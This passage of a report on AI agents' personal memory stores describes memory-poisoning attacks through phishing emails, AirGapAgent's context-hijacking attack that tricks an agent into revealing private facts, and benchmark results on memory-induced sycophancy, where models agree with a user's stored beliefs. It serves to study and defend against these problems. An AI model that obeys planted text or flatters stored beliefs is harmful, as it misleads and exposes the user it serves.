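The preferences in the MIXUA test were at least real instructions from the user. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, GUM turned a phishing email into an entry about one participant's interests. The participant said the entry had a "decently high confidence rating" but "wasn't accurate at all".

An email in someone's inbox is only weak evidence that the recipient cares about its contents. GUM links each entry to the observations behind it, so it had a record of the source, but it apparently gave too little weight to the fact that a stranger had written the text. The sender could cause this error without knowing that GUM existed.

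Suppose a similar email adds the entry "interested in timeshares" to Maya's model. Her travel agent starts including timeshare offers, and her mail agent stops filtering out messages about them. *AI Agents and Memory*, a New America policy brief, describes how a small error, such as a misread time zone, can spread through a chain of services that each handle only a narrow part of the task. Maya would notice the strange offers long before she found the email that caused them.

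### Entries that someone plants on purpose

Shaikh and colleagues warn that advertisers and spammers could deliberately rewrite the model of a user. They expect defences to reduce the risk but not eliminate it without more research.

The danger comes from agents reading emails, web pages, shared documents and messages written by other people or agents. If an agent stores a claim from that text as a fact about the user, another agent may later retrieve it without seeing where it came from. A claim planted by a malicious email can affect tasks weeks later, whereas an ordinary malicious email has to deceive its reader when it is read. In a shared store, the planted claim can also reach agents that would never have opened the email.

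*MemSecBench* (2026) traced planted content from storage to its consequences, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model. On average, 84% of the planted content got through the writing stage and 76% was later retrieved. It shaped the agent's decisions in 54% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50%. The memory systems stopped little of it, and the largest drop came when the agent decided whether to act on what it had retrieved. That step isn't a sufficient safeguard on its own, since about 70% of the planted content that agents retrieved still shaped their decisions.

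### Trusting the source instead of the wording

One defence is to have software score how trustworthy an entry sounds. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that a planted claim can get a high score by sounding confident. The paper proposes scoring the content and the source separately, then using the lower score. If the phishing email's wording scored 0.9 but its unknown sender scored 0.2, the entry would get 0.2.

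Similarly, *SMSR* (2026) offers a proof that no fixed filter that judges entries only by their content can guarantee safety against an attacker who can adapt without limit, because some harmful entry will always pass. The paper concludes that systems must record provenance when they write an entry. This goes a little beyond the theorem, which covers only deterministic content filters and leaves room for other defences, including a randomised one in the same paper. A filter can also catch a lot of planted text without guaranteeing safety.

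Provenance records can be simple. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes four fields: the agent that created the entry, the protocol it arrived through, how trusted the agent was at the time, and a history of changes. If one of Maya's agents turned out to be compromised, she could use these records to find everything it had written.

A record of each entry's source is much less useful if it is lost when an agent summarises several entries. *MemPoison* (2026) includes a simple baseline defence that ranks entries partly by source. It multiplies an entry's score by 0.9 for summaries of past episodes, 0.7 for what the user typed, 0.4 for results from tools and 0.3 for messages from other agents. With these weights, the multiplier for a dubious claim would more than double if an agent moved it from a tool result into a summary. The weights also favour summaries over the user's own words, which seems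 backwards for a personal context model.

A summary should therefore be trusted no more than its least reliable source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps origin labels on summarised information and checks them before an agent acts. *MemLineage* (2026) traces an entry back to its sources and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted ones. Under such a rule, Maya's travel agent could use a claim from an email to decide what to search for, but not where to send money.

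It can also help to store a claim as something a source said rather than as a fact. Instead of "Maya is interested in timeshares", the store would contain "an email from an unknown sender suggests that Maya is interested in timeshares". *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store that kept this distinction, and the system asserted none of the third-party claims in 42 trials. But the trials used only 14 different probes. Even if all 42 trials were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. If repeats of the same probe tend to give the same answer, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

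### Holding entries back

Maya could have caught the timeshare entry immediately if the system had asked her. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations with an optional approval step. When an agent proposes an entry that needs approval, the software shows a reviewer how the entry would change the store. No agent can retrieve the entry until the reviewer approves it.

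The approval step worked technically on all five storage systems that Munirathinam tested, but he didn't test whether reviewers catch false entries. People who have to approve dozens of trivial facts may stop reading them. An optional feature saves effort by approving familiar patterns automatically, but it could let through a false entry that resembles earlier ones.

It would make sense to ask Maya only about entries that come from other people's text or that could affect money, health or safety. She can say whether she wants a timeshare, but she can't confirm a hotel's refund policy from memory, so an agent should check such claims with the hotel.

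Another form of quarantine limits where an entry can go. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that records each entry along with the audience present at the time. The system can use the entry later only if everyone in the current conversation belonged to that audience, and no wording of planted text can change this. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered a prompt, though Liu points out that this follows from the rule itself.

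The rule would keep a stranger's false claim about Maya out of a conversation with the wedding couple, but not out of a private conversation between Maya and her travel agent, because she belongs to every audience. Liu therefore presents the rule as a way to protect confidentiality, not the accuracy of the store's contents.

### Removing false entries

Some false entries will get past these defences, so the store also needs a way to remove them without losing too much else. Munirathinam measured this with PurgeBench, his own benchmark, which plants 30 false entries in a store and then tries to repair it. Its score combines the share of planted entries removed (*E*), how much of the store's usefulness remains (*U*), and how well the repair prevents the planted entries from returning (*R*):

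score = 2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*

Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because *U* is zero. If all three values were 0.8, the score would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The best of the seven methods tested, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. A set of detectors for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because they were designed to find signs of injected commands and leaked passwords, not plausible false statements. The test may favor filtering by source, though, because Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the format whose source field the best method used. He also acknowledges that an outsider's text can cause a trusted agent to write a false entry, which could then carry a trusted label.

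No automatic method could remove planted text from an otherwise genuine entry without destroying the genuine part, so the recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to check. It can also preview its deletions, which are reversible by default.

Losing good entries is a common problem in other tests too. In *MemSecBench*, it was the main reason that selective repair failed. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested a repair method that weakens suspicious entries and then restores those that seem harmless. Restoration raised accuracy from 67% to 85% on EHRAgent, which works with health records, and from 38% to 61% on ReAct, a general agent design. The higher figures come from the best of several settings, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse. Still, the gap is a reason not to delete every entry that came from Maya's inbox because of one phishing email, since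 the same inbox contains the wedding date and her hotel confirmation.

Deletion can also be incomplete. When Munirathinam connected his format to a memory system called Cognee, deleting an individual entry had no effect because Cognee didn't expose the identifier needed to find it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that failing to retrieve an entry doesn't prove it is gone, since traces can survive in other stored records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) notes that earlier research describes verified forgetting as an open problem.

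A false entry can leave traces in summaries, in other agents' notes and in the user's own history. MIXUA records where merged entries came from, which should make the summaries easier to trace, but Wang and colleagues did not test deletion. The history is harder to clean up. If Maya's travel agent had booked a timeshare tour because of the false entry, it might have written back "booked a timeshare tour", and that entry would be true. Unless the store also recorded why the agent made the booking, deleting the original entry would leave what looks like solid evidence that Maya likes timeshares.

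## Applying stored goals, preferences and style to a task

Even if every entry in Maya's personal context model is true and a search returns the right ones, her travel agent still has to judge whether an entry bears on the task, decide how much weight to give it, and choose between entries that favour different flights. Mistakes in these judgments are hard to spot afterwards, because the agent can cite a true entry as the reason for each bad choice.

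### Three flights

Suppose Maya asks for a flight to the wedding and adds "get me there rested". The agent finds three.

| Flight | Price | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight, with four hours in an airport | $310 | She is saving for a house deposit | She asked to arrive rested, and lost sleep could trigger a seizure |
| Direct, leaving at 7 a.m. | $540 | She may prefer morning flights | She would have to get up at about four |
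| Direct, leaving at noon | $420 | She can sleep normally | It costs $110 more than the cheapest |

All three flights cost less than Maya's $600 budget, so the budget doesn't rule any out. Her savings goal favours the overnight flight, but the agent can't tell from that goal how much discomfort she would accept to save $110. She set the budget specifically for travel, so it is a better guide to what she will pay for a flight than a general wish to save. The agent can still use the savings goal to choose between two flights that suit her equally well.

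Maya's preference for morning flights is an inferred entry with a confidence of 0.6. Suppose a morning departure is worth $50 to her if the entry is right, and she would pay $50 to avoid one if it is wrong. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $50 = $10, far less than the extra $120 the 7 a.m. flight costs. The agent should book the noon flight, or recommend it if booking requires her approval. Her habit of writing emails without greetings is irrelevant to this choice.

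If the noon flight cost $650, her request would be harder to interpret. "Get me there rested" could mean she would pay more for sleep, but she didn't mention money. The agent should tell her that the most restful flight is $50 over her limit and let her choose.

### An order of precedence

An agent can resolve many such conflicts by giving priority to the user's present instruction, then to declared entries, then to inferred entries. Maya gave her present instruction for this trip, whereas she wrote her declared entries for trips in general, and she may never have seen the inferred ones.

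The companies that make the models have their own rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that the spec's chain of command gives every instruction an authority level. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what the developers allow. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi adds that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level.

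OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how a model should use memories and past conversations to understand what someone wants. A memory is therefore treated as evidence of the user's wishes, which is weaker than an instruction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may consider that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets them correct it.

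A stored preference can't have more authority than the user it came from. If the developer of a travel app tells its agent to offer only partner airlines, Maya's stored dislike of one of those airlines doesn't cancel the developer's instruction. The agent can still rank that airline last.

Text from outside the conversation has even less authority. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside tool outputs, attachments and quoted text as information. Thezvi finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version. By the same logic, saving an email's contents as an entry shouldn't give them Maya's authority. An entry such as "always book the airport hotel" is an instruction if Maya wrote it, but only a claim if it came from a hotel's newsletter.

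*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, describes its role in training Claude models as crucial. Anthropic recognises three kinds of "principals" whom Claude should help: the company itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Tool results and stored entries aren't on that list, so an instruction inside one would carry no authority of its own.

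The authority of messages from other agents is harder to determine. When Maya's orchestrator briefs the travel agent, it acts in the user's role but has only the authority Maya gave it. OpenAI's new version partly addresses this by barring a model, as thezvi notes, from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. If Maya has ruled out overnight flights, the orchestrator can't make one acceptable by asking a specialist to book it.

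The travel agent may also mistake the orchestrator's interpretation for Maya's own words. If the orchestrator turns "get me there rested" into "find a comfortable flight", the agent might choose a business-class seat on the overnight flight. A brief should therefore quote her instruction and keep the orchestrator's interpretation separate.

### Where the order fails

The order of precedence doesn't help when the current instruction leaves out something important. In another of OpenAI's examples, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from anywhere nearby for under $20. The model has access to an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy, but the user never told the model about the allergy. Nothing in the request conflicts with it, so a model that only looks for conflicts would place the order.

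OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the earlier order and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It counts ordering without mentioning the allergy as a failure, and it also objects to adding the note without asking, because the user may not want to share that information with a new restaurant. The example is a little contrived, since, as thezvi points out, pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and someone with a severe allergy is unlikely to order it. But it shows why an entry's rank shouldn't be the only consideration. An inferred entry may be too uncertain to determine the order and still be a good reason to ask, especially if ignoring it could put someone in hospital.

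The order also fails when the user gave a standing instruction to guard against what they expected to want later. Suppose someone tells an assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. If the latest instruction always takes priority, the standing one is useless. OpenAI wants the model to check first, then order the cake if the user confirms the exception. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions plutôt que de suivre*, the model shouldn't ask if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, because the rule was about the user's own impulses.

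thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly, with a rule that takes considerable effort to undo. This would suit some users, since a single confirmation is easy to click through. But a firm lock on Maya's $600 limit could also stop her from buying an urgent ticket to see a sick relative. A delay that she chooses in advance, with an exception for emergencies, would give her more protection than one question without making the limit absolute.

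An entry the user declared long ago can also be a worse guide than one inferred more recently. Suppose Maya set her travel budget two years ago and has since approved four fares above it, each about $800. She may well be willing to pay $800 now, but the agent still shouldn't raise the limit itself, because a wrong guess would cost her money and asking her to update the entry takes only a few seconds. For something trivial, such as whether she likes aisle seats, the agent could reasonably follow her recent choices.

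OpenAI's examples would be more useful if more of them were hard. thezvi complains that many have answers that several principles would support, so they don't teach a model which principle to apply when principles conflict. A model may also fail to follow even the clear rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

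### Facts that intrude and beliefs that get agreement

Over-personalisation means letting irrelevant stored facts about the user shape an answer or action. In May 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a sign he hadn't requested, which he traced to the new memory feature. He had to tell ChatGPT to "ditch the sign" to get the image he wanted. He objected that he could no longer control what went into the context.

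*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two versions of this problem. Cross-domain leakage occurs when a fact from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. For example, Maya's agent might mention her house deposit in a toast for the wedding. Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when a model agrees with a stored belief on a question that calls for an objective answer. If Maya's model recorded that she believes house prices always rise, an agent might tell her to buy now instead of explaining the risks.

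The benchmark has 200 questions for each of the two problems, plus 100 that a model can answer well only by using a stored fact. Each question comes with 4 to 16 invented memories, listed in the model's system prompt. Another language model grades the replies. Each model answers every question in the first two groups three times and fails a question if any reply shows a clear problem. It answers the other 100 questions once and fails a question unless it uses all the relevant memories.

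| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use relevant memories fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 33.5% | 94% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 38% | 98.5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7 | 47% | 99% | 21% |
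| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5% | 97% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 96.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 61.5% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 99.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, partly because the researchers generated the questions with a search program that selected for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. When they paired the questions with random memories from other samples, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Counting the worst of three replies also raises the rates. For a model at the median leakage rate of 53%, the share of individual replies that failed could be as low as 22%, because 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is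 about 0.53.

By the same calculation, the median sycophancy rate is still at least 72% of replies. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that these questions are close to what real users would ask. But the search program selected them the same way as the leakage questions, so this claim needs evidence from real conversations.

Six people also ranked eight of the models, and their rankings agreed closely with the automatic ones, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude. This supports using the benchmark to compare models. It is weaker evidence that the rates themselves are accurate, because people could rank one model below another and still find most of its replies acceptable.

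GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little, but they also failed to make full use of relevant memories more than half the time, so they may have leaked little partly because they made little use of memory in general. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost always used the memories it needed, so a model can limit leaks and still use relevant memories. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither were models that reason before answering. The reasoning version leaked more in the Qwen3 family but less in the Kimi K2 family.

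Many of the leaks followed recognisable patterns. Some occurred when a broad theme connected two unrelated subjects, and others when the question happened to repeat a phrase from a memory. Models also applied facts about the user to someone else in a similar situation. If Maya asked for travel tips for a colleague going to the same wedding, an agent that made this mistake would apply Maya's $600 limit to the colleague.

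Sycophancy was common across every type of belief. The average failure rate was highest for financial questions, at 98.6%, but there were only four of them. Questions that invited the model to affirm the user's sense of who they are averaged 94.9%, and those in which the user claimed expertise averaged 92.0%.

### Hiding, filtering and regrouping entries

Both problems arise partly because the model receives every memory at once. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a similarity filter, which removes memories that aren't close enough in meaning to the question. As they raised the threshold from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. The strictest filter therefore worked mostly by removing what the model knew about the user. When they had another language model select the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and failures to use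 relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%. This is a better tradeoff, though the method barely affected sycophancy.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the memories and changed only how they were arranged. In their simplest version, a language model sorts the memories under eleven fixed headings, such as health, finance and schedule. A more flexible version can add up to two new headings when several memories need one. A third divides each heading into subcategories. The researchers tested all three versions on PersistBench with seven models, and also tried a similarity filter and several prompts from the original study.

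The table shows averages across the seven models. The sycophancy column and a few other figures are calculated from the published results for each model or from the published differences.

| How the model received the memories | Leakage | Failed to use relevant memories fully | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% | 97% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% | 96% |
| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% | 95% |
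| Headings and subcategories | 52.0% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Similarity filter at 50% | 24.4% | 71.3% | 92% |
| Plain list, told to ignore memories unless necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% | 85% |
| Plain list, with an automatically optimised prompt | 56.2% | 19.4% | 92% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average. All seven models improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The sorting is also cheap, since preparing 500 sets of memories cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model. But the benefit is modest, about as large as the differences between two teams' results on the same benchmark. With plain lists, GPT-OSS-120B leaked on 59.5% of questions in the original study and 51% in this one, while GLM-4.7 leaked on 47% and about 58%.

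The optimised prompt, which had looked promising in the original study, instructs a model to separate directly relevant memories from merely related ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. On these seven models, it helped somewhat with sycophancy and with using relevant memories, but it didn't reduce average leakage. Developers should test such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

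The effects of a blunt instruction to ignore memories varied widely between models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut leakage from 64% to 4% and sycophancy from 100% to 48%, but raised failures to use relevant memories from 0% to 47%. Maya's agent could then rarely bring up her house deposit at the wrong moment, but also fail to consider her budget when it is relevant.

Headings could also cause problems for someone like her. If her epilepsy is listed under "health", an agent booking her flight may skip it as irrelevant. Hannoon and colleagues found that their method works best when each memory clearly belongs to one subject, and that leakage persisted when a memory spanned several. Each set held at most 16 memories, so headings may be either more or less useful in a store of several hundred.

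None of the arrangements reduced sycophancy much. This makes sense because a stored belief is usually on the same subject as the question. Maya's view of house prices belongs under "finance", where an agent would look when she asks about buying a house. At 50%, the similarity filter removed so many memories that failures to use relevant ones reached 71%, yet sycophancy stayed at 92%.

A better approach would be to label entries by what an agent may use them for. "Wants a garden" is evidence of what Maya wants, so it should affect which houses an agent suggests. "Thinks house prices always rise" is evidence of what she believes, so an agent could use it to decide which risks to explain, but not to forecast prices. Neither study tested such labels, and a model that ignores an instruction about opinions might ignore a label too.

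### Filling in the blanks of a tool call

PersistBench covers conversations and leaves tool-using agents for future research. A misapplied preference is harder to notice in a tool call, where it becomes a value in a field. Maya can easily notice a stray remark about her savings in a chat reply. But if the travel agent instead caps its flight search at $300, she sees a list of cheap flights and doesn't know that more expensive ones were left out.

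People rarely specify everything a tool needs. For the wedding flight, Maya gave only a destination, a date and a wish to arrive rested, so the agent has to fill in the other details.

| Field | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination and date | As requested | Present instruction |
| Maximum price | $600 | Declared entry |
| Overnight connections | Excluded | Present instruction, supported by a declared entry |
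| Departure time | Any | The inferred preference is too weak to exclude flights |
| Cabin | Economy | No entry, so the agent uses a default |

The departure time shows how a tool's design can give an entry too much weight. Many search tools offer a filter for morning flights. If the agent uses it, a 60% guess becomes a strict requirement, and the noon flight never appears. The agent should search without the filter and use the preference only to sort the results. It should also tell Maya which assumptions it made, as OpenAI recommends for the job offers, so she can correct them.

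A good test of personalised tool use would check each field in a tool call against a known answer. The agent should fill some fields from an entry in the user model, leave others blank even when an entry seems relevant but isn't, and ask the user about the rest. The test should also score the fields separately from task completion, since an agent can complete a booking with the wrong price limit.

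PersistBench can at least suggest which errors to expect. A model like GPT-4o, which often overlooked relevant memories, might leave the price limit blank. One like Grok 4, which used relevant memories well but leaked on 86% of the leakage questions, might fill it in correctly and then add a limit based on the house deposit. But choosing a value for a field is a different task from writing a reply, so both predictions need testing.

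### Replying to Maya and writing as Maya

An agent can use an entry about style to adapt its own replies to Maya or to write to other people in her name. The entry "writes short emails without greetings" describes only her own writing, so an agent shouldn't infer from it how she wants the agent to write to her.

The user is usually the best judge of the style of an agent's replies. Infobae reports that OpenAI has removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec because the right style depends on the person, their language and their culture. The user's feedback and context now serve as evidence of which style is right. If an agent gets the style wrong, Maya notices immediately and can ask for shorter answers.

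An agent can adapt its style to the user but must not change the substance of its answers. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once said they were a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should present the arguments on both sides unless the user has explicitly asked for a partisan view. It can reasonably give a lawyer a more technical answer than a teenager, but a user's politics shouldn't determine which arguments it presents. thezvi worries about what a model will infer from being warned about something so basic. The sycophancy rates in PersistBench suggest that the warning is necessary, although a written rule won't be enough by itself.

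When an agent writes as Maya, the recipient sees any mistakes before she does. If the agent uses her brisk office style in a message to the wedding couple and offends them, she may never find out. The style entry's confidence of 0.8 reflects how likely it is to describe her emails in general, not how likely she is to write that way to close friends.

The agent would do better to look at a few messages Maya has sent to the same couple, or to other friends if there are none. These could show whether she uses nicknames, how she signs off, and how much she usually writes when someone shares good news. But old messages also contain other people's information. The agent has to copy her style without the content, or an old promise to bring the cake could turn up in the new reply. Even a reply that sounds exactly like her could give away something private.

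Explicit rules about form are much easier to follow and check than a writing style that no one has described. Agents using MIXUA remembered most of their users' rules about filenames and dates, but Maya has probably never put into words what makes an email sound like hers. The MIXUA result is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could write convincingly as her.

A fair test of imitation would hide an email that Maya sent and give the agent only its recipient and the facts it contained. People who know her could then try to tell the agent's version from hers. The test should include a plain, polite version that doesn't try to imitate her, because short practical emails sound much the same whoever writes them. It should also cover several kinds of recipient, because an agent that learned only from her office email could sound like her to colleagues but not to friends.

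Even if an agent could imitate Maya perfectly, she may not want it to write every message. She might be happy for it to confirm a dinner reservation in her style but prefer to write the congratulations herself, because the couple would value knowing she had made the effort. She can record this preference as a declared entry, and the mail agent should then leave her a blank reply instead of a draft.

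## Enforced limits on what each agent can read

A user could tell her mail agent never to mention her epilepsy, and the agent would usually comply. But the diagnosis would still be in its context window, so the agent could include it in a summary by mistake or be persuaded by a stranger to reveal it. It is safer to have separate software decide which entries each agent receives, as in the five-part design from the Global Memory Workshop, because an agent can't reveal an entry it never received.

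In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue for backing up an agent's plain-language instructions with such rules. A model may interpret "sensitive data" differently from one conversation to the next, whereas a rule that a certain agent can't open a certain folder has only one meaning. A conventional program can enforce that rule even after someone has tricked the model. The researchers still want plain-language instructions for describing tasks, but not as the only safeguard.

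### A permission check, step by step

In the design by South and colleagues, an agent that wants access presents three tokens, which are small signed files. One identifies the user and comes from the service she logs in with. Another identifies the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which links the other two. Suppose Maya's travel agent asks for her preferences for the wedding trip. A check built on these tokens could run as follows:

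1. The software verifies the agent's token, because any program can call itself Maya's travel agent.
2. It verifies Maya's token and her signature, so that the agent can't use her permission to read someone else's entries.
3. It compares the purpose of the request with the purpose in the delegation token, which is to arrange the wedding trip.
4. It looks up the categories Maya has granted. Travel is on the list and health is not. If she has neither allowed nor forbidden a category, the software asks her.
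5. It checks that the permission hasn't expired and that Maya hasn't revoked it.
6. It removes details that the permission doesn't cover, such as the old bookings behind a preference.

Software can reliably compare signatures, dates and labels, but it can't verify that a stated purpose is the real one. Redaction can also require judgment, unless someone has marked in advance which details to remove.

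South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the access rules in plain English, a language model translate them into a formal policy, and the user review the result. In their example, a user allows access to the directories for a project but not to financial folders, and the model adds a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". If the model missed a second financial folder, the software would enforce the incomplete policy as strictly as a complete one. The researchers acknowledge that the translation step still needs testing, and they warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start granting them unread.

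### AirGapAgent: choosing entries before the conversation starts

Broad categories don't fit every task. A restaurant needs Maya's phone number but not her age, and writing a rule for every combination of fact and task would be tedious. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) has a language model decide which facts each task needs, and keeps that model away from anyone who might want to influence it.

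The researchers wanted to protect users against a third party, such as a restaurant's booking system, that tries to get more information than it needs. The attacker knows what kinds of facts the user's agent holds and how the agent works, but can't change the agent's instructions and can ask only one question. It uses that question to misrepresent the situation, an attack called context hijacking. In one example, the attacker claims that aliens are invading and that revealing the user's age will help save the Earth, and the agent agrees to answer. Context hijacking is harder to defend against than a request for a bomb recipe, which a model can always refuse, because there are situations in which the agent should share most personal facts.

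AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. One, the minimiser, reads the user's task and profile and selects the entries the task needs. The other talks to the third party and has only those entries. The third party's messages cannot reach the minimiser, so they cannot change what it releases. If it has released only the user's name and phone number, the third party cannot trick the second model into revealing the user's diagnosis.

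The researchers generated 20 fictional profiles with 26 fields each and paired them with eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a doctor's questions. Gemini Ultra labelled which fields were appropriate to share for each task, and the researchers inspected its labels. The table shows results for an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks, with multiple-choice answers.

| Agent | Appropriate questions answered | Private facts protected | Appropriate questions answered, under attack | Private facts protected, under attack |
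| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra with the whole profile | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra with a minimiser | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 with the whole profile | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 with a minimiser | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool with a story about aliens. The minimiser helps even when a model is fooled, because it limits what the model can reveal, but how much it helps depends on how well it selects which facts to release. The attack can't reach the minimiser, so GPT-4's fall from 97.0% to 86.8% must come from private facts that the minimiser released by mistake and the second model withheld until the attack.

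With Gemini Ultra, the protection reduced usefulness by about ten percentage points. Bagdasarian and colleagues propose that when an agent lacks a fact it needs, it should ask the user, who can approve the release of just that fact. This step, which the scores don't include, would recover some of the lost usefulness but interrupt the user more often.

On the full set of fields and tasks, the minimiser withheld about 90% of the private facts. It released the user's home address 17% of the time, even though the labels marked the address as private in all eight tasks. A fixed rule would have blocked it every time, so a developer could use fixed rules for facts like this and leave only the doubtful ones to a model.

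An agent can also guess what it hasn't read. When the questions were open-ended, the agent often answered a question about pets instead of refusing, even though the minimiser had always withheld that field when it was private. The scoring counted any answer as a failure, even an invented one, so it overstated the leaks. But some guesses will be right. For example, an agent can often guess a person's name from their email address, and if Maya's travel agent is told "no overnight connections", it might guess that she has a health condition.

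Later work applies the same idea to messages in both directions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes firewalls that make outgoing personal data less specific and force incoming messages into a structure that suits the task. It also describes MCP Interceptors, control points that can inspect, change or block traffic between an agent and its tools.

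### Limits based on who was present

The audience rule in Liu's *Authorization Before Context* is mainly meant to prevent leaks between conversations, though it can also limit the spread of planted entries. A personal agent talks to its owner in private and also joins conversations with other people. Something it learned in one conversation can end up in the prompt for another, because the participants pry or because the list of participants is unclear.

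The rule needs no language model. In symbols, an entry *F* may enter the prompt for a conversation *C* only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

where V(C) is the set of current participants and Aud(F) is the audience recorded with the entry. Suppose the wedding couple are called Priya and Tom. If Maya mentioned her house deposit to her agent in private, the entry's audience is Maya alone, and it can't appear in a group chat with the couple. Something she said in the group chat can appear when she talks to Tom alone, because he already heard it.

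The software reads the list of participants from the messaging channel. If the list is missing or inconsistent, the software assumes that anyone might be reading and admits only public entries. It did so in all 16 test scenarios that called for it. A direct search returns the same "not found" message whether the store has no record or has one that the participants may not see, so refusals reveal little. However, the system relies on the channel to identify the participants correctly, so it can't detect a stranger using a participant's account.

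In Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios, the software blocked the forbidden entries, as the rule guarantees, and admitted the permitted ones. The test didn't measure whether the agent's replies were good.

Liu accepts that the rule sometimes blocks too much. If Maya tells Priya and Tom separately that she needs a quiet hotel room, the agent can't use either entry in the group chat, even though both know. The system could only fix this by working out who knows what, and a wrong conclusion would cause a leak. The system also lets only the owner see summaries that might combine information from several audiences.

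The rule is a poor fit for sharing between Maya's own agents. It treats human and software participants alike. If her specialists counted as participants, one she installed next month would have missed all her earlier conversations, so it would receive only public entries and Maya would have to repeat her $600 budget. To avoid this, she would need a way to add agents to an entry's audience, but Liu leaves widening audiences to future work.

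### Letting the user choose the level of detail

*Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide how much detail to release, so that services don't learn more than the user intended. It doesn't rely on a language model to enforce this, since the model will sometimes misjudge what is private.

Puda records the pages a user visits and prepares three versions of that record. The most detailed contains addresses, titles and summaries of the pages. The next contains only keywords, which can still include the name of a town or an illness. The least detailed contains categories that a language model selects from a fixed list. The model can't add anything else, so it can't accidentally include the name of a hospital.

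To test this, eight people browsed the web in the roles of 20 fictional residents of Japan, whose interests ranged from K-pop to hot springs. An agent then proposed trips for each character. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the proposals from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the character's preferences, whether they offered something new, and whether the reasons given were valid. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the full history's benefit over the basic profile alone remained.

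| Information the travel agent received | Average score | Share of the full history's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.28 | not applicable |
| Basic profile | 3.30 | 0% |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 | 42% |
| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 | 65% |
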